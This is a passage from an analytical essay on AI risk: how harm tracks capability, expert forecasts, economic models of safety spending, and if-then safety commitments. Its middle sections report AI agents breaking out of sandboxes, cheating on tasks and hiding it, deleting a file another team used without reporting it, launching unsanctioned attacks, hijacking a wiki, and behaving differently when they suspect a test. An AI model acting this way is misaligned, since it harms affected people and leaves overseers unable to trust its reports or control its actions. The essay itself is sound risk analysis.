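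The answer varies within cybersecurity. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and considered how AI would affect each. Some aspects improve, some get worse, and some stay the same. A large technology company may well reach the safe end of the curve while a local hospital is still near the peak.

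### What a system can do and what it does

The argument so far has been about people who use AI to do harm. For harm that nobody asked an AI system to do, the system's propensity to cause harm matters as much as its capability, and the two don't always rise together.

A more capable model can be less likely to overstep its limits. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 was better at finding software flaws than the earlier Mythos 5. In tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

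Other developers' models differ even more. The security startup Gray Swan measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent gets a good score without properly doing the job. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent was meant to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

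| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least and also completed every test on the Zero Energy network, so a very capable model need not behave badly. Google's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, which suggests the differences depend on how a company trains each model, not just on which company it is.

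But propensity can also rise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with something the target relies on, such as shared software. An AI system simulated everything outside the model, so nobody was in danger, and AISI had turned off the filters that normally block such behaviour. Between those two generations, OpenAI's models became more able to attack a network and more inclined to do so without permission.

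A model's propensities can harm real people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an AISI test in which Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and in nine of the 43 runs it went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

An AI model that rarely behaves badly can still do a lot of harm. If Mythos 5.2 really is 13 times less likely to overstep its limits, using it 13 times as much in similar situations would bring the number of cases back to where it was. Each case might also be worse, since a model that is better at hacking can do more with a stolen password.

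The percentages also don't measure how often ordinary customers will have trouble. The tests set up situations that encourage a model to cheat, and most office work probably has fewer of them. Dismissing cheating on small tasks might still be unwise. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the Gray Swan results, mentions research by Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously in other ways.

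### Models that recognise a test

Good behaviour by AI models in tests may not carry over to real use, because the models often write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 did so more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. In AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of the model raised the possibility of an alignment test in 96% of cases.

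A test in which nearly every run contains such a remark can't show whether the model behaves worse or the same when it sees no sign of a test, so the fall from 39% to 3.1% is weaker evidence than it first appears. Asking a model whether it cheated doesn't help much either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it.

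### Why METR called the risk low

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The company rated this risk low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, reviewed this assessment in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher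 risk.

The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that its feedback did not change their conclusions. Some of the nonpublic material made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggests, so someone who read only the public report would probably be too reassured.

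If risk is low mainly because AI's capability is limited, that is reassuring only until capability grows. It is also hard to tell how much more capable models must become before the risk is no longer low. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 in June on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and couldn't find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model chose poorly which information and measures of success to focus on.

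Progress has also sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November METR estimated capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion to the October review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

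Some smaller dangers may already be possible. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents used inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on its own without people knowing. A minimal rogue deployment is far from a catastrophe. But if harm from misalignment follows the jump curve, a lack of serious harm before the jump is poor evidence about what comes after it. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

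### The argument that effects will be slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against assuming that harm grows in step with capability. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. By "normal" they mean that people and institutions will shape AI's effects and have time to do so.

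Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on separating capability from power, by which they mean the ability to change the world. A system may be able to plan a company's spending well but have no power over it, because nobody has given it access to the accounts. People grant such access gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that a system will first have to prove itself in less important work, and that one that takes instructions too literally or lacks common sense would fail long before anyone trusted it with something critical.

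Inventing a method, developing products that use it and spreading those products through society are separate stages, each with its own delays. Factories took about 40 years to get much benefit from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work, not just replace the steam engine. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but most used it so little that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

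Good test results may not predict how well a system performs in real work. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases once hospitals used it. Failures like this make cautious institutions more cautious. Companies also have a business reason to be careful. Cruise's robotaxi business closed after its accident, while Waymo's safer one grew.

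Narayanan and Kapoor think the best defences against misuse are usually outside the model. A model can't easily distinguish a fraudulent email from an honest request to a colleague for the same document, but an email filter can check who sent the message and where its links lead. Defenders can use AI too. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will cause accidents and serious social problems, but think a sudden catastrophe from a misaligned superintelligence is too speculative to plan around.

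Some of what happened in 2026 supports the view that harm grows more slowly than capability. Waymo still has fewer than 5,000 cars, and humanoid robots mostly remain behind barriers. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) finds that call centre employment is only 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, even though chatbots seem well suited to answering customers' calls. The PHP flaws did little damage, partly because people who had warning took ordinary precautions.

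Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI spreads slowly through cautious institutions is weaker when a company already has the users. X added Grok's image editing to a network with an enormous audience, and the tool produced millions of sexualised images in days. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts with Muse, Meta's AI agent, in a month and a half. People don't seem to need decades before they try an agent, though Narayanan and Kapoor would point out that many of those who signed up may hardly use it.

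AI companies also adopt their own products quickly. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a critic's claim that Claude is "leading" 26% of AI development tasks. The people with the newest systems are therefore also among those who give them the most responsibility.

Attackers are the biggest exception, because a criminal can use AI to try to steal patients' records without the approvals, training and insurance that a hospital needs before it gives an AI agent access to them. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC described in November had taken less than three months. Slow adoption may even make this worse, because attackers with new tools will first find the businesses that take months to install security fixes.

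The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a harder case for the distinction between capability and power. Nobody had given them access to the platform, but they were good enough at hacking to get it, so their capability turned into power without anyone's permission. Narayanan and Kapoor could correctly reply that OpenAI had weakened the safeguards and that people at Hugging Face ended the attack. The case suggests that their argument is stronger where the obstacles are physical or institutional, as in medicine and robotics, than where the obstacle is software that an AI system can break.

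### Why counting incidents can't settle it

Incident databases can't settle whether harm grows in step with capability, because they count only what people report, and reports can come late. Moody (2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, at one point imitating an administrator's name by using a near-identical Cyrillic letter. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public, so a count of public reports during that time would have missed it.

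The number of incidents found also depends on how hard people look. Anthropic missed an intrusion in its first search and later had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access. A company that did no such search would have found fewer incidents and looked safer. If more companies search properly, the count will rise even if their systems behave as before.

As more people use AI, the number of incidents can rise even while the rate per user falls. If a million people using AI agents report 100 incidents one year and four million report 200 the next, the total has doubled but the rate has halved. An insurer setting a price per customer needs the rate, while a police force deciding how many officers to hire needs the total. Waymo publishes its mileage, so researchers can calculate a rate, but companies that run office agents rarely publish anything comparable.

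Counting incidents also gives an unwanted form on a police website the same weight as a fatal crash. Weighting them by severity would help, but it wouldn't solve the largest problem, which is that the worst outcomes may be too rare to have happened yet.

Suppose ordinary AI incidents kill 200 people a year, and there is also a 1% chance each year of a disaster that kills a million. The disaster accounts for an average of 10,000 deaths a year, or 98% of the expected total. But there is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without a disaster, and the records would then show 2,000 deaths, the same as if the chance of disaster were zero. If safer products halved the ordinary deaths during that time, the trend would look excellent even though it left out nearly all of the risk.

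We can learn more from near misses, because they show which parts of a possible disaster have already occurred. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, the main missing part was a destructive aim. But a near miss doesn't show how likely the missing part is, and people reasonably disagree about that. The past record is therefore a poor upper limit on what planners should prepare for.

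## The argument for planning in proportion to the possible effects

Since past harm is a poor guide to the worst that AI could do, planners need another basis for deciding how much to prepare. One answer is to prepare in proportion to what advanced AI might do. This is the idea behind Asilomar principles 20 and 21. It is also behind the *Science* paper by Bengio and colleagues, who think society's response falls far short of the rapid progress that many experts expect. Neither text sets out the argument step by step, but it comes to roughly this:

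1. Advanced AI may have very large effects.
2. Nobody knows how large they will be or when they will come.
3. Some of the possible harms cannot be undone.
4. Preparation takes time.
5. Being unprepared costs more than preparing too early.
6. So the effort people put into preparing should match the possible effects of advanced AI, not only the harms it has already caused.

### Two meanings of "commensurate"

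Principle 20 calls for care and resources in proportion to the overall importance of a profound change in the history of life. Principle 21 calls for efforts in proportion to the "expected impact" of the risks, which in risk analysis means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. The two standards can lead to different levels of effort, as these invented figures show.

| Risk | Chance in ten years | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
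|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty medical software | 50% | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Pandemic from an AI-designed virus | 0.001% | 50 million | 500 |

The pandemic deserves far more attention than the software if we judge by importance, but half as much if we judge by expected impact. But if the pandemic's chance were 0.1% instead of 0.001%, its expected impact would justify 50 times as much attention as the software, and nobody can measure such small probabilities well enough to tell these two chances apart.

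The second reading is close to normal practice. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the international standard for risk management advises ranking risks by impact weighted by likelihood, then dividing effort in proportion. Neither reading accounts for whether the effort works. If $1 million would fix the medical software and no amount of money would make the pandemic less likely, all the money should go to the software. It would be better to fund any measure that prevents more expected harm than it costs.

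### What 272 experts expected by 2030

Saeri and colleagues mainly wanted to find out which AI risks experts consider most severe. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see each other's ratings and reasons in between. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

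The list had 24 risks, and each expert rated only the ones they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this twice, once assuming that nobody would take new measures against AI risks and once assuming that governments and organisations would take pragmatic, cost-effective ones. The table shows the average chance they gave of catastrophic harm for four of the risks they rated most severe.

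| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Even with pragmatic measures, all 24 had at least a 5% chance.

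These figures are high partly because the definition of a catastrophe is broad. It covers more than a million deaths, but also a loss of more than $100 billion, which a few hurricanes have caused, or comparable damage to something like democracy. US agencies commonly value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that rate, a million deaths equals $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. An expert who put 20% on "catastrophic" may have been thinking mostly of financial losses. In forecasting tournaments where a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people, the estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%.

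The choice of experts probably raised the figures too. Only 20% of the 826 people the researchers contacted directly or through colleagues completed the survey, and others volunteered. People who study a danger tend to take it seriously. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) do. They describe their results as consistent with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but by that standard 2% is consistent with 20%.

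It would also be a mistake to combine the risks as if they were independent, which would turn a 10% chance of catastrophe from each of 18 risks into an 85% chance of at least one. The categories overlap, since an AI system that helps to make a biological weapon could belong in either of the first two rows, and many events would set off several risks at once.

The study is therefore weak evidence for any particular number. But the first premise is only that the effects may be very large, and even if the true chances were a tenth of the experts' figures, the chance of the most severe risks would still be about 2%. Few governments would ignore a 2% chance of a million deaths within five years.

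### Harms that cannot be undone

The third premise is plainly true of individual harms such as deaths. It's much harder to show that AI could permanently damage humanity as a whole. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish between a severe but recoverable disaster and three permanent outcomes: extinction, a collapse of civilisation that nobody can repair, and the loss of human influence over the future.

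An AI failure leads to one of these outcomes only if it has serious effects in the real world, it spreads widely, people fail to stop it, and they then fail to recover. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step needs its own evidence. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, is evidence that AI agents can break out of a test and do something consequential, but not that they could stop people from recovering, because Hugging Face recovered.

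Permanence matters for planning mainly because it rules out learning from the first disaster. Engineers made cars safer by studying crashes, which they could do because each crash affected only a few people. Safeguards against a harm that might be permanent and affect everyone have to work the first time.

### How much should a country spend?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has tried to put a figure on the right amount of preparation. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes it for granted that companies will develop advanced AI and that it might kill everyone. In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing this risk, and after some years the disaster either happens or doesn't. They should spend more on safety until another dollar spent on it is worth no more to them than another dollar of consumption. This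 gives the formula:

**s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V**

Here *s* is the share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk, *δ* is the risk, *V* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, and *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.

For a rough lower bound, Jones takes *δ* to be 1%. An average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. He assumes that spending 1% more reduces the risk by 0.01% of its current level, which seems a modest effect. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

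If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the population. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

The full model also accounts for spending becoming less effective as it grows. In the main version, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The next table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

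| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 0.1% | 0 |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| People also value one future generation as large as today's | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. The average depends heavily on the range of risks he allowed, which was 0% to 2%. When he raised the upper limit to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

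The weakest assumptions are about how much the spending would reduce the risk. Nobody has tried spending even 1% of a year's GDP on AI safety, so Jones had to guess. In the US, that would be more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026), and there may not be enough trained researchers to use it well. Jones told Gilson in an interview that he couldn't say what the right number was, only that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That conclusion is more believable than any of the percentages, but someone who thinks the risk is very small, or that research can't reduce it, could accept the whole model and still conclude that nothing should be spent.

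### How fast AI is advancing

Governments take a long time to respond. The EU's ban on tools for undressing people in photos took effect almost a year after Grok began producing such images by the million. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that it already takes years to understand a new technology and work out a response, and that institutions may not speed up just because AI does.

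Suppose a safety standard takes three years to write, and the systems it is meant for are four years away at the current rate of progress. The standard will be ready a year early. If progress becomes 1.4 times as fast, the systems will arrive about seven weeks before the standard, and if progress becomes 1.9 times as fast, about 11 months before.

Both multipliers come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the previous section's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. METR's staff worked at the company for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test results. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast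 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8), but the figure falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from all developers. METR guesses that AI's contribution to the research explains about 80% of the current acceleration.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to messier work. He still considers the finding significant, partly because METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

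In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind had reported no significant acceleration in its own progress, in an account that accompanied Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Then, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026)).

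Google's situation may have changed in those weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been less precise than the October account. AI can also be a major factor in progress without speeding it up, if other sources of progress are declining. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration across the industry on three of four measures. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. If so, planners may have less warning and less time to prepare.

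### Forecasts that were too slow

Past forecasts are another way to judge how much warning people get. In October, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions about AI with the progress of the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

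Todd expected faster progress than most, but still predicted that AI would solve only 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would first solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's computer-checked solution to one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median guess.

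Not every forecast was too slow. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described a very rapid rise to superintelligence. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by two of the scenario's creators (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later revised that estimate to about 75%. Eighteen months is also a short time over which to test forecasts, and those that were too slow may share a cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so his forecasts were often halfway between the faster trend and the older one. If other forecasters did the same, their errors are closer to one shared mistake than to dozens of independent ones.

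Todd found that forecasters had been roughly right about the wider economy. Most expected AI to have had no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't. So the record shows that new capabilities can arrive years before experts expect them, but not that their effects on the world do. The first finding matters more to a government preparing for cyberattacks, where capability turns into harm quickly, and the second matters more to one preparing for mass unemployment.

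### When early preparation is worth its cost

Bengio and colleagues write that "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation". They give no figures for either, and whether they are right depends on the kind of preparation.

Suppose there is a 2% chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion, and a plan would prevent a tenth of the damage. The plan is worth 0.02 × 0.1 × $10 trillion = $20 billion on average. Training inspectors and stockpiling protective equipment for $1 billion would therefore be well worth the money, even though there is a 98% chance that nobody will need them. A halt to AI development that costs the world $1 trillion would not be. Even if the halt prevented all the damage, it would be worth only $200 billion, and the chance of disaster would have to be above 10% to justify it.

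Waiting can also be better than preparing early. If a clear warning will come three years before the danger and preparation takes one year, planners can wait for the warning, when they will know better what to prepare for. The case for starting now is strongest for slow work, such as training specialists, and weakest for measures that an emergency order could put in place in a week.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

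When planners multiply a danger's probability by its size, even a very unlikely danger can outweigh all the others if someone claims it is large enough. Suppose humanity could have a million billion descendants. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would then mean an average loss of a million lives, more than in most wars. By this reasoning, anyone could demand a fortune to prevent a disaster that almost certainly won't happen. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

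The case for preparing for AI doesn't depend on numbers like these. Jones counts only people alive today, and in his model very small risks justify no spending. Under his main assumptions, the cut-off is roughly a third of 1%. People who think the risk is one in 10,000 therefore disagree with him about the evidence, not about how to treat tiny probabilities.

The chance that any one programme makes the difference may still be small. If a $1 billion programme reduces a 1% risk by a thousandth of its size, it has a one-in-100,000 chance of saving the country. For 340 million Americans, that is 3,400 lives saved on average, worth $34 billion. Safety policy often deals with chances this small. Very few drivers, for example, will need their airbag on a given day. But the estimate depends on a guess about how well the programme works, which a promoter can easily exaggerate.

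### Rules that come too early

Rules for AI written in 2015 might have concentrated on programs that play board games. Rules written today could also focus on the wrong systems, and laws are hard to repeal. Rules could also entrench the largest companies, since a company earning tens of billions a year can easily pay for a $10 million safety review, but a start-up with ten employees cannot.

Waiting doesn't guarantee better rules. Chan and colleagues warn that rapid progress could push governments into hasty decisions, such as restrictions that are too broad or unenforceable. A government that has already hired experts and learned how to test AI systems is less likely to panic, and much useful preparation of this kind doesn't restrict anyone.

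Bengio and colleagues suggest that rules restricting companies should tighten if AI advances quickly and relax if it doesn't. The rules would focus on the few most powerful systems and spare low-risk uses and academic research, which would help start-ups that build on existing models. They would do less to help a new company trying to build one of the most powerful systems, because it would pay as much for the review as an established rival. The experts in the Delphi study gave concentration of power an 11% chance of causing catastrophic harm even with pragmatic measures, so a safety rule that protects the largest companies might add to that risk while reducing another.

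### What delay would cost

Delay could also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year, and advanced AI might find treatments for much of what kills them. If it could halve the number of deaths, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so a year's delay would prevent more deaths than it caused only if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. A smaller reduction in risk might be enough, because halving deaths is a very generous assumption, and because most of the people saved would be old, which matters if we count years of life. But the comparison shows that a delay of several years needs a strong justification.

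Jones reached a similar conclusion in earlier work, where he asked what risk people should accept in return for much faster economic growth. He was surprised to find that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality, because extra years of life remain valuable even as people get richer and extra money matters less to them. As a counterpoint, Jones cites a 2024 paper by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, which shows that it can be best to adopt a powerful technology later if the harm it causes is irreversible.

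The loss of AI's benefits is a strong objection to slowing AI down, but a weak one to most preparation. A hospital that installs security updates doesn't delay a cancer drug. Preparation conflicts with AI's benefits only when a safeguard holds back a system that would have been safe, and then the safeguard's supporters need to count the benefits people lose.

### Harms that are already here

Critics also worry that talk of future catastrophes draws attention away from people whom AI is harming now, such as the women and children in Grok's images. Bengio and colleagues think society needs to deal with both present and future risks, and that this is easier because the two often share causes and solutions. For instance, requiring companies to report incidents helps with both fake nudes and rogue agents.

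Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, goes further and argues that familiar harms could together cause a catastrophe. In his scenario, disinformation, cyberattacks and inequality get worse, weapons become easier to get, and these problems aggravate each other. A country divided by disinformation might, for example, respond badly to an attack on its hospitals. All this happens even though no country or company dominates the world, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI system has unlimited ambitions. Bales claims only that the scenario is plausible enough to investigate, and he deliberately leaves out the ways AI might help. If he is right, work on present harms also addresses the largest ones.

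These replies don't remove the competition for money and time. A legislature that spends a month on superintelligence can't spend the same month on fake nudes, and researchers also have limited time to divide between problems. Proportionate planning still gives present harms due weight, because their probability is 100%. A small improvement that is certain to help thousands of people can easily do more good than a speculative project aimed at a larger harm.

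### General resilience

If forecasts are unreliable, it may be better to prepare for trouble in general than for particular scenarios. Good backups help after a cyberattack, a software fault or a flood, and a well-run public health service helps in any epidemic, whether or not AI contributed to it. The attacks of autumn 2026 support this view, since ordinary security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. General measures also remain useful if AI turns out less dangerous than people fear.

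This objection applies to one way of preparing, not to preparing in general. How much to spend on resilience still depends on how bad things might get. Some dangers also need specific measures. Backups don't prevent a thief from copying a model's weights, and a strong health service doesn't help a company find out whether its newest model would try to evade oversight. Specific plans are most useful when a danger is easy to describe and the response takes a long time to build.

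### Which premises the conclusion needs

The argument does not need the third premise. A disaster that killed a million people would be worth preparing for even if the survivors fully recovered within ten years, and so would a recoverable financial loss of $10 trillion. Permanent harm raises the stakes and makes it riskier to learn by trial and error, but someone who thinks human extinction is fantasy can still accept the conclusion, even if they also ignore future generations, as Jones does.

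The argument also doesn't depend on AI progress accelerating. If Google's October account is a better guide than METR's, planners have more time, but preparations that take a long time still have to begin before the danger arrives. The second premise, that the date is uncertain, is mainly a reason to choose preparations that remain useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly. It doesn't by itself justify spending more, because the danger may also be far away or never come.

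The first and fourth premises are essential. If the chance of very large effects were one in a million, or if people could prepare fully after the first clear warning, there would be little reason to start now. The fifth premise is true of cheap preparations but often false of expensive ones, so it should be checked for each proposal.

The argument also assumes that preparation works, though this premise is usually left unstated. In Jones's model, how well preparation works matters as much as the size of the risk, and there is less evidence about it. The experts in the Delphi study thought pragmatic measures would remove nearly half of the catastrophic risk from dangerous capabilities, but each expert imagined a different set of measures, and they weren't asked which ones would be effective. Adding the premise changes the conclusion slightly, so that effort should be in proportion to the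 expected harm it can prevent, which may be much less than the harm AI could do.

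## How plans tie safeguards to capability, and what has been done

Several AI companies have adopted plans, often known as if-then commitments, that tie safeguards to what a system can do. Such a plan needs a test of the system's capabilities, a capability threshold (a level of capability fixed in advance), a safeguard that must be in place once a system reaches that level, and someone with the power to insist on it. The plan doesn't require predicting when a system will reach the threshold, just as a town can measure a river and close its floodgates at a set level without predicting the weather.

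The plan still needs a little forecasting, because safeguards take time to build. If floodgates take two hours to close and the river can rise half a metre an hour, the water mark for closing them has to be at least a metre below the top of the bank. A company that needs a year to secure its computers against foreign spies must set its threshold a year's progress below the level at which a stolen model would be dangerous. If progress becomes twice as fast, that margin lasts only six months.

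### A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns misaligned systems that people rely on for important work. The fourth concerns AI that automates research, especially AI research, because this could bring all the other dangers much sooner.

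Anthropic can meet the fourth threshold in two ways. Its models might become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or the company might "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, and twice as fast as they ever have without such help over at least three generations of models. In the second case, automation must also plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

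Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years' progress in one. If developers normally get a threefold gain each year from more computing power and another threefold gain from better methods, their total gain is ninefold a year. At double the rate, it would be 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

No single test can measure this, because the company has to estimate how fast it would progress without AI, which it can't observe while using AI all the time. In an August report, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its progress by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted version, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). That newsletter article credits a bot as co-author but quotes the company's filings at length. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to measure, as the wide range around METR's later estimate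 shows.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amendment to the filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models. The announcement is therefore consistent with its report on Mythos 5.2 from a day earlier, which stated, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold.

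Acting on expectations makes sense because test results show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic admitted in its filing that it had noticed a past acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a test result. Zinner points out that Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

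The policy lists what the company plans to do at this threshold:

- run ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats from staff or from AI systems
- assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by examining their internal workings
- get better at breaking its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try
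- publish reports on all this, with outside review

Anthropic has made progress on the fourth item. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters in October, nearly three months ahead of schedule. None of the five measures requires the company to stop training or releasing models. The policy describes the goals in its safety roadmap, which cover much of this work, as public goals and "not hard commitments".

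The fourth part of the plan, enforcement, is the weakest. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic itself decides whether it has met a threshold. Outside reviewers comment on its reports, and staff have a procedure for reporting violations. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must show that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough.

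### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that the risk from a system is acceptable, with evidence for each step. Britain has long required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms.

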